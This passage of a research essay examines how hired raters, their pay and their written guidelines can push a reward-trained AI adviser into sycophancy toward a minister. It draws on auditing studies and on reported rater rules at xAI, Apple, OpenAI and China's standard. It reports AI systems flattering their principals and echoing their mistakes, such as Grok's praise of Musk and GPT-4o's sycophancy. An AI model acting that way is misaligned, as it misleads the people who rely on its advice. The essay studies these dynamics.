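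Saboteurs and deferential raters have opposite motives, but they could have a similar effect on the minister's panel. A candid rater chooses the agreeing answer in 30% of mixed pairs. A saboteur who makes the same judgments but reverses every mark chooses it in 70%, and a deferential rater in 90%. Adding a saboteur to a candid panel therefore does two-thirds as much damage as adding a deferential rater, and adding a rater who marks at random does one-third as much. The contractor was right that one person in hundreds hardly matters, but bad working conditions can drive many people to the same behaviour.

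### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, much as the minister's office would hire its own raters. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and followed both groups for two years.

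In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, while other factories reported paying about 24,000. The lower fee would not normally have covered the cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of them. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in the reformed group without warning. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

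The colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system to see how honest the ordinary auditors were. Auditors there had reported that 7% of their readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, were above the legal limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

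The reform cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them than when the factory had hired them. The result therefore cannot be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

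The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the checks. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to attract clients even with checks in place. The reform also did not make every auditor honest, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under it still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

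For AI raters, the most important finding is that the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. A vendor's contractors might be candid when they rate a general chatbot and deferential when they rate the minister's adviser, so a principal could capture a panel of ordinary people. The fee also matters, because auditors whose fee did not cover the measurements had good reason to skip them. A rater who has five minutes for each pair has the same reason not to open the traffic counts.

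### Who pays for a bond rating?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

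When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the change.

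Higher ratings may also be more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that issuer-paid agencies became better than investor-paid ones at predicting default. On that reading, the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues observed reflected better information. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither arrangement reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and at best equally accurate.

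Investors also have an interest in the ratings they pay for. Some insurance companies want bonds that pay high interest but carry a good rating, because regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to higher-yielding bonds, especially the kind insurers usually buy, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022). Replacing one interested payer with another may only change the direction of the bias. If a construction company, rather than the minister, paid the raters, they might favour the toll road just as much.

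The bond studies are weaker evidence for capture than the Gujarat experiment, because no one assigned the payment models at random and no one can measure a bond's true risk the way they can measure smoke. The studies also suggest that reputation can restrain a paid judge from favoring the payer, since defaults eventually expose a bad bond rating and the agency that issued it loses credibility. A contract rater has no public reputation to lose, and the vendor may have closed the project before anyone knows how much traffic the new road carries.

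### Does the rater know whose view to defer to?

A Gujarat auditor knew who the client was and that the client wanted a reading below the limit. Contract raters often work through one or more companies without learning who will use the model, let alone what that person believes. No survey has measured how many raters know this. Several workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study knew that they were working on Google's products, and Sama's staff used Meta's own software. But a rater who knows that the client is Google can infer almost nothing from that about which answer to choose on a question about a toll road.

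Keeping raters unsure which answer the key favours protects candor better than appealing to their honesty. Suppose the vendor removes the minister's name from the prompts, and a rater who needs eight weeks to find new work thinks it only 55% likely that the key favours the agreeing answer. Choosing that answer is then worth 35 cents to the rater, while an honest mark is worth 50 cents, so the rater chooses B despite being poor and easy to replace.

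The protection is weaker for an adviser to one person than for a general chatbot. The minister's office will keep asking about the same road and the same forecast, so a contractor who rates the answers for a few weeks could probably work out who is asking. The vendor knows who the client is from the start and has the most to lose if the client leaves. It can use the gold questions and written instructions to pass on the client's wishes without naming the client.

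Such instructions can encourage candour, as on OpenAI's Project Lily, where contractors check that answers are not too sycophantic, but they can also discourage it. If one worked example showed an answer like A as the better one and raised the rater's confidence from 55% to 80%, the value of choosing A would rise from 35 cents to $2.12, and the rater would switch to A even without having heard of the minister.

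## Can written guidelines make raters mark candor as a fault?

Written guidelines can make honest raters with secure jobs mark down candid answers, because a rater's job is to apply the rules, including rules they dislike. An office that controls the wording would not need loyal raters or a slanted entrance test. Experiments show that people copy worked examples and follow detailed instructions closely, and leaked documents show that AI companies give raters rules on politically sensitive subjects. But no known guideline tells raters to penalise candor towards the person an adviser serves, so it remains an inference that guidelines could be used this way.

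### Rules that sound neutral

A rater following rules against "unhelpful negativity" and for "respect for settled decisions" could mark down Answer B, which warns that 25,000 vehicles a day will not cover the loan. The answer is negative, and it casts doubt on a project the minister has already announced. Both rules also have legitimate uses. An adviser that finds fault with every plan wastes the minister's time, and a rater can reasonably mark down an answer that dismisses the road and suggests nothing else. Once parliament has approved a road, an official who asks for a construction timetable doesn't need another argument about the route.

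Suppose the office's form gives each answer up to ten points. In the first version of the guidelines, four of those points are for warning the minister about problems that could change the decision. In the second, the office replaces that line with two others worth two points each and changes nothing else.

| What raters score | Points available | Answer A (agrees) | Answer B (corrects) |
|---|---|---|---|
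| Both versions: statements match the evidence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both versions: clear and courteous writing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First version only: warns of problems that could change the decision | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total under the first version | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Second version only: avoids unhelpful negativity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second version only: respects settled decisions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total under the second version | 10 | 7 | 6 |

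Answer B gets full marks under the first version and loses to A by a point under the second, although accuracy is still the largest item on the form. A rater who thinks B is the better advice has to report that A won, and can do so in good conscience. An outsider reading the new guidelines would find no rule favouring the minister's forecast.

The margin is thin, though, and depends on how raters read one word. A rater who considers a warning about an unpayable loan helpful negativity would give B both points on that line, and B would win 8 to 7. The office could prevent this with a worked example that labels an answer like B unhelpful.

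A rule that treats criticism of the minister as sensitive can do harm without lowering anyone's score. Suppose raters must pass any pair that touches on the minister's record to a supervisor, who rarely sends it back. Even if all forty raters are candid, the reward model learns little about what they think of the toll road. The adviser would then probably still agree with the minister's mistakes about 40% of the time, as before, instead of 1%. This rule also has a decent justification, since an AI system could defame a named politician by inventing accusations.

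When a rule does change scores, the earlier one-third threshold applies to pairs instead of people. If raters choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time when they follow a captured rule, and judge the other pairs candidly, training starts to make the adviser more agreeable once the rule decides more than a third of the mixed pairs. This happens even if no rater is loyal, dependent or like-minded. The most conscientious raters do the most damage because they apply the rule most reliably.

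### How closely do people follow instructions?

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied how the few examples in crowdworkers' instructions affected the questions they wrote for 14 datasets used to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple wording pattern, and about 60% of the questions in the finished dataset had the same pattern. In Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and about 59% of the workers' questions had the same pattern.

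To check whether those tasks simply call for such questions, the researchers asked ten people to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. With samples, the usual pattern made up 68% of the questions for one task and 32% for the other. Without them, it made up 38% and 8%. Ten people is a small group, but the differences are large. The five datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many samples, so longer lists did not solve the problem.

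The pattern also affected models trained on the questions. A small model trained only on questions with the usual wording averaged 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. A larger model had a narrower gap, averaging 54.5 and 50.

These people wrote questions rather than comparing answers, so the percentages do not apply to raters' marks. But rating projects often also ask people to write model answers or critiques, and copying the examples would be just as easy there. If all eight worked examples in the minister's guidelines rated the answer that agreed with the minister as better, raters who wrote sample answers for the adviser would probably write ones that agreed too. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, perhaps a different random selection for each worker. An office that wanted candor could include some cases where the minister is right and some where the minister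 is wrong.

An experiment on judgments is closer to the panel's work. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a single written belief. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group reported whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

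Annotators who gave their personal feelings agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 72.5% with a short definition and 93.7% with detailed guidelines. A brief phrase like "be constructive" may therefore change little, because raters will interpret it according to their own opinions. The office would need pages of detail to override those opinions, and these would be harder to present as a request for good manners.

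Suppose, for simplicity, that every annotator has the same chance q of giving the usual label to any post. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which makes q about 85% when they rely on personal feelings and 97% when they follow detailed guidelines. If the minister's raters followed a captured guideline that closely on every mixed pair, they would choose the agreeing answer 97% of the time instead of 30%. A single round of training would then raise the adviser's agreement from 40% to 95%, even at β = 1. Real raters might resist more than these annotators, who had little reason to think their guidelines were wrong.

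Röttger and colleagues see legitimate uses for prescriptive guidelines. A social media company, for example, needs moderators to apply its policy rather than their own. They also argue that writing down the belief raters are meant to apply lets people see and challenge it. That holds for the minister's panel only if someone outside the office can read the guidelines.

Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement among raters means that someone has misapplied the rules or that the rules need more work. The minister's office could therefore treat a candid rater's dissent as an error, and use the disputed pair as a gold question when deciding which raters to keep.

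### What xAI told its tutors

The fullest public account of political guidelines for raters is a February 2025 Business Insider report on Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a training document that warned them about "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It set out ten principles for rating Grok's answers, such as being unbiased, not moralising and not following popular narratives uncritically. The document fit Musk's public promise of an alternative to chatbots he considered woke.

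Worked examples gave the principles much of their meaning. Each had a question, an answer from Grok, a short analysis and a verdict, such as "a shining example of what Grok should be" or "a violation of our principles". One question was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. The analyst rated this a violation and objected that the word "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes".

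A lesson like that could harm an adviser on subjects far from race. Answer B might grant that the official forecast is 40,000 vehicles a day and then qualify it with a sentence beginning "however". Raters who had learned to treat that word as a sign of bias might mark down the qualification, which is the part the minister needs.

Another example encouraged candor instead. Grok had answered a question about the US government's response to the border crisis with a list of official measures, and xAI rated the answer a violation because it ignored the government's critics. An adviser trained on that example would be less likely to repeat the ministry's plans to the minister. The document was still in use in early 2025, so it probably dates from Joe Biden's presidency. Musk opposed Biden's border policy, so candor about that government would not have hurt his interests.

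Some of the other examples are hard to object to. One praised answer called the "one-drop rule" antiquated and simplistic. Under that old American doctrine, a single Black ancestor makes a person Black. None of the ten principles requires Grok to praise Musk, and the only one that names him forbids Grok to impersonate him unless a user asks.

The document also instructed that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". A rater could use this against Answer A, for confirming the minister's belief, or against Answer B, for denying it. The document also told tutors to reject answers that find merit on both sides when only one side has any, but the tutor has to decide which side that is. Like the short definition of hate speech, rules this loose leave the result to the raters' own views, so the choice of raters matters more.

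The tutors disagreed about the rules. Four felt the training methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one of them spoke of training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". The same worker made the claim, mentioned earlier, that xAI's process seemed designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. This was one person's impression, and none of the documents Business Insider described included a political test for tutors. Another worker, who had experience elsewhere in the industry, called the job "very normal work" that only seemed unusual because of Musk. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the University of Oxford, thought xAI stood out as the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance. xAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

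In late 2024 xAI also started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors challenged Grok on subjects like feminism and socialism, and encouraged openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. Someone who shares Musk's outlook may sincerely consider this neutral. In a separate project about images, four of the ten samples xAI gave tutors were openly political, including cats holding Trump signs. If tutors copy samples as readily as the question writers did, the choice of samples could matter more than any principle about being unbiased.

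In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company asked the team on a Thursday night to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning. More than 200 people completed them. On Friday night xAI sent the people it was dismissing an email saying that it no longer needed most generalist tutors and would focus on specialists. The tests sorted people by their strengths and interests, and nothing suggests that they covered politics, so the layoffs do not support the claim about filtering. But they do show how quickly a tutor could lose the job, and that risk gives anyone who dislikes a guideline a reason to apply it anyway.

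### Grok's praise of Musk

Two months after the layoffs, Grok began calling Musk the greatest person in modern history, fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk wrote that people had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a model misbehave. Engadget wrote that many of the questions looked straightforward and that the praise had started around the time of an update, Grok 4.1. xAI appeared to be deleting the posts and did not address the outlet's questions.

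No public evidence supports blaming the tutors for the praise, although Musk's company employs them and writes their guidelines. The known tutor document contains no rule in Musk's favour, and tutors had been using it for at least nine months before the praise began. The tutors may not have scored the relevant behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of the update, describes how the company used AI reasoning models as reward models to judge qualities such as style, personality and alignment.

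xAI can also change Grok's behaviour without any raters. As Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company rewrote Grok's instructions over a weekend in July, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments. An incident in February 2025 had favoured Musk more directly, when Grok blocked results saying that he and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, not the tutors, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

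xAI's test before the launch could easily have missed such a narrow fault, as could OpenAI's check of InstructGPT with new labelers. In two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic, Grok 4.1 beat the old model 64.78% of the time, but hardly any of those comparisons can have involved asking whether Musk is fitter than LeBron James.

### Apple's sensitive topics

Guidelines for Apple's raters are more relevant to criticism of leaders, if the reports about them are accurate. In September 2025 Politico compared two sets of rules for annotators in Barcelona, where about 200 people worked on Apple's AI models for the contractor TransPerfect. Apple had issued the newer set in March, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple had added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and places such as Taiwan and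 Crimea to a list of sensitive topics, and removed sections on intolerance and systemic racism. Particle News' *Apple disputes report of AI guideline changes tied to Trump's return* mentions a new category, "Apple Brand Impacts", which required annotators to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive.

The newer rules mentioned Trump 11 times, up from 3. In one example that appeared in both sets, a user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical". According to MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense*, the older rules classed the question as a possible example of discrimination based on political affiliation. Under the newer ones, annotators had to scrutinise the word "radical" because it might seem inflammatory and could stereotype a whole group. 9to5Mac noted that the rules on how the model should ultimately behave regarding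 Trump did not change.

Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said that it regularly updates the topics on which vendors test its models. It did not deny the particular edits. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims false but did not specify which ones he meant. He said that the company had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the past year and that none had changed any policy.

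AppleInsider saw the new rules as routine maintenance. It took "controversial" to mean that the model must answer on a topic with more consideration, context and evidence. It also saw nothing unusual in asking annotators to flag content that might disparage Apple's executives.

A rule that demands evidence can improve candid advice if the adviser is able to meet it. Suppose the minister's raters accept a correction only if it cites the traffic counts in full, and half of the adviser's corrections do. Candid raters then choose the agreeing answer 30% of the time against a cited correction and 90% of the time against an uncited one. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of correction apart, an adviser that agrees 40% of the time before training will agree only about 2% of the time after training at a β of 5, and nearly all its corrections will cite the counts. At a β of 1, agreement falls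 only to 35%. Citing evidence doesn't help under a rule against disparagement, because raters who follow it mark down whatever reflects badly on the minister, however well supported it is.

The reports on Apple do not describe what happened to an accurate criticism of an executive once an annotator had flagged it, so the brand category may or may not have counted against candid answers. Time pressure might also matter. The guidelines run to 125 pages, and *This is Capitalism* (Luciana, 2026), an account by an outsourced worker on Apple projects in Spain, describes intense pressure to meet impossible productivity targets. Röttger and colleagues warn that annotators need time to consult long guidelines. Raters without that time may well treat "sensitive" as a warning and choose the answer least likely to cause trouble.

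### Raters who mark down flattery

OpenAI gives some of its raters instructions that discourage deference. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, partly to make the model less sycophantic. They summarise what the user wanted, then critique several versions of the reply and score them from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. The GPT-4o episode described earlier gave OpenAI good reason to write such rules, as did lawsuits alleging that the model's sycophancy had contributed to several suicides.

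Rules like these could also make deference a fault on the minister's panel. But the project's reviewers don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Answer A can confirm the forecast of 40,000 vehicles in restrained, professional language, and a reviewer who has never seen the traffic counts would find nothing sycophantic in it. OpenAI probably has other people checking facts, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but an office that copied only the rule against flattery might end up with an adviser that still agreed with the minister, in a more sober tone.

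One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Contradictions could easily defeat a rule against sycophancy. If another rule rewarded tact, a rater judging Answer B would need to know which rule took priority.

OpenAI is also in a different position from the minister. Its raters mark down flattery of users, and the company suffers when users come to harm. A closer parallel would be a rule about answers that criticise OpenAI itself. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. Many companies would want the same, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's raters mark down criticism of it.

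### China's annotation standard

China's national standard *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), sets rules for raters and took effect on 1 November 2025. Organisations that follow it must give annotators written rules and examples for recognising risky content. Annotators must answer risky prompts with "positive guidance", and when they compare answers in safety data, the preferred one must not contain risky content. They must also pass an exam covering the rating rules and relevant laws. Those who fail a later exam lose permission to work, at least temporarily. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail inspection, the organisation must discard the batch.

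Whether such rules penalise candor depends on what counts as a risk. The standard gives two safety examples, neither of them political. One concerns pirated software. In the other, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, and the preferred answer explains that physics rules it out, as a good adviser should.

The standard relies on a companion document for its list of risks, whereas the 2024 draft had its own list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated that draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and explains in a note that "safety" there included censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. If the companion document's list is similar, annotators who compare answers in safety data cannot prefer one that criticises the party, however accurate it is.

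That comes close to an example of state guidelines that make candor a fault, but the companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is mainly for AI services that can influence public opinion, not for advisers to officials. CSET doubts that the companion's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. The final annotation standard also requires ordinary answers to be accurate and objective. It recommends that safety items make up at least 3% of the data, whereas the draft set a minimum of 30% for one type of training data.

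### When an AI system does the grading

Developers can also replace raters with an AI grader. They give this model a prompt, some answers and a set of written principles, and ask it to choose the answer that fits the principles best or to score each one. They can then use its judgments to train a reward model, as they would use human marks, or use the scores directly to train the policy. A grader can judge far more answers than forty people could, and developers can change its principles in an afternoon.

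An AI grader has no contract to lose and no career in the ministry, so it would lack the incentives that turn employees into yes men. But whoever writes its principles keeps control and probably gains more. Suppose the minister's forty raters follow a captured guideline on half of the mixed pairs and ignore it on the rest. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and after one round at a β of 5 the adviser agrees with the minister's mistakes 83.5% of the time. An AI grader that follows the same guideline on 95% of the pairs, and otherwise judges like a candid rater, would choose the agreeing answer 87% of the time. The adviser would then correct the minister about once in 9,000 mistakes.

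The same reliability would help candor if whoever wrote the principles wanted candor. Even then, the grader might have its own bias, since language models tend to agree with users.

One document can guide both people and models. When OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* in 2024, it planned to use the principles as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, and was working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. By 2025 it was training its models to align with the principles, but it noted that the public version might not include every detail, and outsiders can't challenge details that are left out.

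Nobody outside the companies knows how much the models of 2026 rely on AI graders. xAI used them at scale for Grok 4.1 in late 2025, and TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* calls this part of a growing industry trend. But in September 2026 OpenAI was still hiring hundreds of people for Project Lily, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. So human raters and their guidelines still matter at leading companies.

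Replacing human raters with AI would also remove the main way the public learns about guidelines. The rules at xAI, TransPerfect and OpenAI became known because journalists obtained documents written for large workforces, and some of the workers agreed to talk. If the minister's office used an AI grader, perhaps only two or three officials would see the principles. Nobody would apply them to Answer B by hand and notice that the more accurate answer had lost.

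## Is it enough to recruit raters who share the principal's views?

Recruiting raters who share the principal's views can be enough to capture an adviser, even if the guidelines are fair, the jobs are secure and every rater is honest. This works only if the raters share the particular mistake the adviser ought to correct, and age or nationality is a poor guide to whether they do. Nobody has published an experiment that trains an adviser on raters chosen for agreeing with one principal. The evidence comes instead from studies of whether people prefer agreement in general, and of how raters' backgrounds and attitudes affect their ratings.

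### Why an honest rater marks the correction down

The retired road engineer on the minister's panel sincerely expects 40,000 vehicles a day. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the true figure is 40,000 rather than 25,000, then reads Answer B, which cites ministry traffic counts that are four times as likely if 25,000 is right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the engineer's odds in favour of 40,000 fall from 9:1 to 9:4. The engineer is still 69% sure of 40,000, so marks Answer A as better.

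A rater with no opinion about the road starts at even odds, ends up 20% sure of 40,000, and so marks B. Both raters gave the evidence the same weight and reported what they believed. The engineer would mark B only if its evidence were more than nine times as likely under the lower figure as under 40,000. Paying for accuracy would not help, because the engineer already thinks A is the accurate answer.

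Shapira and colleagues use the term self-agreement for a rater's tendency to favour answers that match the rater's own beliefs. It harms the adviser only where the belief is wrong. If the road did attract 40,000 vehicles a day, the engineer would be a good rater, better than a candid person who knew nothing about roads. Self-agreement also favours the principal's view only on subjects where the rater and principal agree. A loyal rater might defend any of the minister's projects, whereas the engineer might think the minister's railway plans are absurd and reward every answer that criticises them.

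### What happens when the minister changes course?

Like-minded raters teach an adviser the principal's present beliefs, and its answers will not necessarily change when those beliefs do. If the minister studied the traffic counts and accepted 25,000, loyal and dependent raters would favour answers that give the new figure, but the engineer would still favour 40,000.

The table compares two panels, each half candid, under the earlier assumptions. The adviser starts out giving 40,000 in 40% of its answers, and β is 5.

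| The other half of the panel | Adviser says 40,000 while the minister believes it | Adviser says 40,000 after the minister accepts 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal or dependent raters | 83.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Like-minded raters who still believe 40,000 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The adviser in the bottom row would now wrongly contradict the minister most of the time. An official who tested candor by counting disagreements might conclude that the adviser had become independent.

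Real training might not produce such a clear difference. If the minister expects 40,000 in every prompt, the engineer's marks fit equally well with the lesson that 40,000 is the right figure and the lesson that the adviser should agree with the minister. The reward model could learn either, or some of both. Prompts with a different mistake would help separate the two lessons. For example, if a user wrongly expected only 10,000 vehicles, the engineer would mark down an answer that agreed. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias behind sycophancy is a preference for whatever stance the prompt expresses, so it can favour opposite errors on the same topic.

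Some like-minded raters, such as party supporters who get their view of the road from the party, would also change their minds when the minister did. Over several quarters, their marks would look much like those of loyal raters.

### Do raters prefer agreement anyway?

A principal might not need to recruit for shared views if most people already reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or assertive, then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

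The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that workers preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful answers. But strong training can enlarge a modest preference. If raters chose agreement 56% of the time, an adviser that initially agreed 40% of the time would agree 69% of the time after one round at a β of 5. This calculation leaves out the preference for truth, which favours the correction when raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects.

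Sharma and colleagues tested outside raters on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared a persuasive answer that endorsed each misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair. None was the user who held the mistaken belief, and they could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. They reported results by difficulty but not by what the crowdworkers already believed, so they could not isolate how much raters favored answers that matched their own views. The crowdworkers very likely shared some of the harder misconceptions, though.

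The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive wrong answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the wrong answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the wrong answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The wrong answers were unusually strong, each the best of 4,096 attempts. For the toll road, Answer B would probably do better if it explained why the forecast was too high than if it only gave the lower number.

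These results are from 2023, and the newer audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is less worrying, because much of the preference for agreement they found was on claims where the user was right. On valid factual claims, Chatbot Arena's users and Anthropic's crowdworkers each favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14%, and raters in Community Alignment favoured it by 4.1%. Rewarding agreement with a correct claim is reasonable, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. A minister who is right nine times in ten might therefore get a somewhat deferential adviser even if every rater were candid.

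Raters were not consistently more careful when the stakes were high. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% among Anthropic's crowdworkers. It stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. Raters also preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, as some ministers may be.

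The clearest experimental evidence comes from people who receive the advice. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

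The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In it, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the reply higher if they thought a person had written it, but they preferred the sycophantic version either way. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, and the difference held when the researchers controlled for demographics and other traits.

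*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling a like-minded panel to reward objectivity may therefore do little good, since an answer that confirms 40,000 may seem objective to the engineer. But the participants were judging advice about their own behaviour, real or imagined, in personal conflicts. An outside rater has no such personal stake in whether the minister was wise to plan the road.

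### People who rate answers to their own questions

Because of that difference between users and outsiders, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement, which their mixed-pair statistic measures, is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They call this author-coupled labelling. Someone who puts a mistaken belief into a prompt presumably holds it, so self-agreement applies to every such prompt, whereas an independent rater shares the belief only by chance.

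Using independent raters instead of the people who wrote the prompts could make a large difference. If a fifth of people hold a mistaken belief, independent raters resemble the earlier panel with eight deferential members out of forty, which reduced the adviser's agreement to 12%. If only the people who wrote the prompts rate the answers, all the raters hold the belief and the adviser almost always agrees.

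Recruiting like-minded raters undoes the benefit of independent labelling. The minister's forty raters are outsiders who never write a prompt, but if they all share the minister's mistake, their marks will be about the same as the minister's own. Their formal independence would then only make the result look more credible.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that a rater may favour an answer because it seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Separating raters from users would weaken self-agreement but might leave this preference for kind answers in place.

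Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the available evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections and found by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users. That fits the conjecture. Across all claims, however, the preference was slightly stronger among Anthropic's crowdworkers (+10.6%) than in Chatbot Arena (+8.6%). Those crowdworkers are an awkward comparison group because they chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The collections also differ in other ways. For example, the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, so one may be better written as well as more agreeable.

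The experiments on personal conflicts point slightly the other way. Participants who discussed a real conflict of their own rated the sycophantic answers 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. For those who only imagined being in the dispute, the difference was 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. If a real stake always strengthened the preference, the difference should have been largest for the real conflicts. But those conflicts were deliberately mild, and the participants discussed them in an eight-round chat, while the others read a single reply. A proper test would have the same people rate answers to their own prompts and to other people's, on the same subjects.

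### OpenAI's thumbs-up data

The GPT-4o update described earlier is the best-known real case of training on ratings from the people who asked the questions. These users are the extreme example of raters who share the principal's views, because they are the principal. OpenAI had a sensible reason to train on their ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer.

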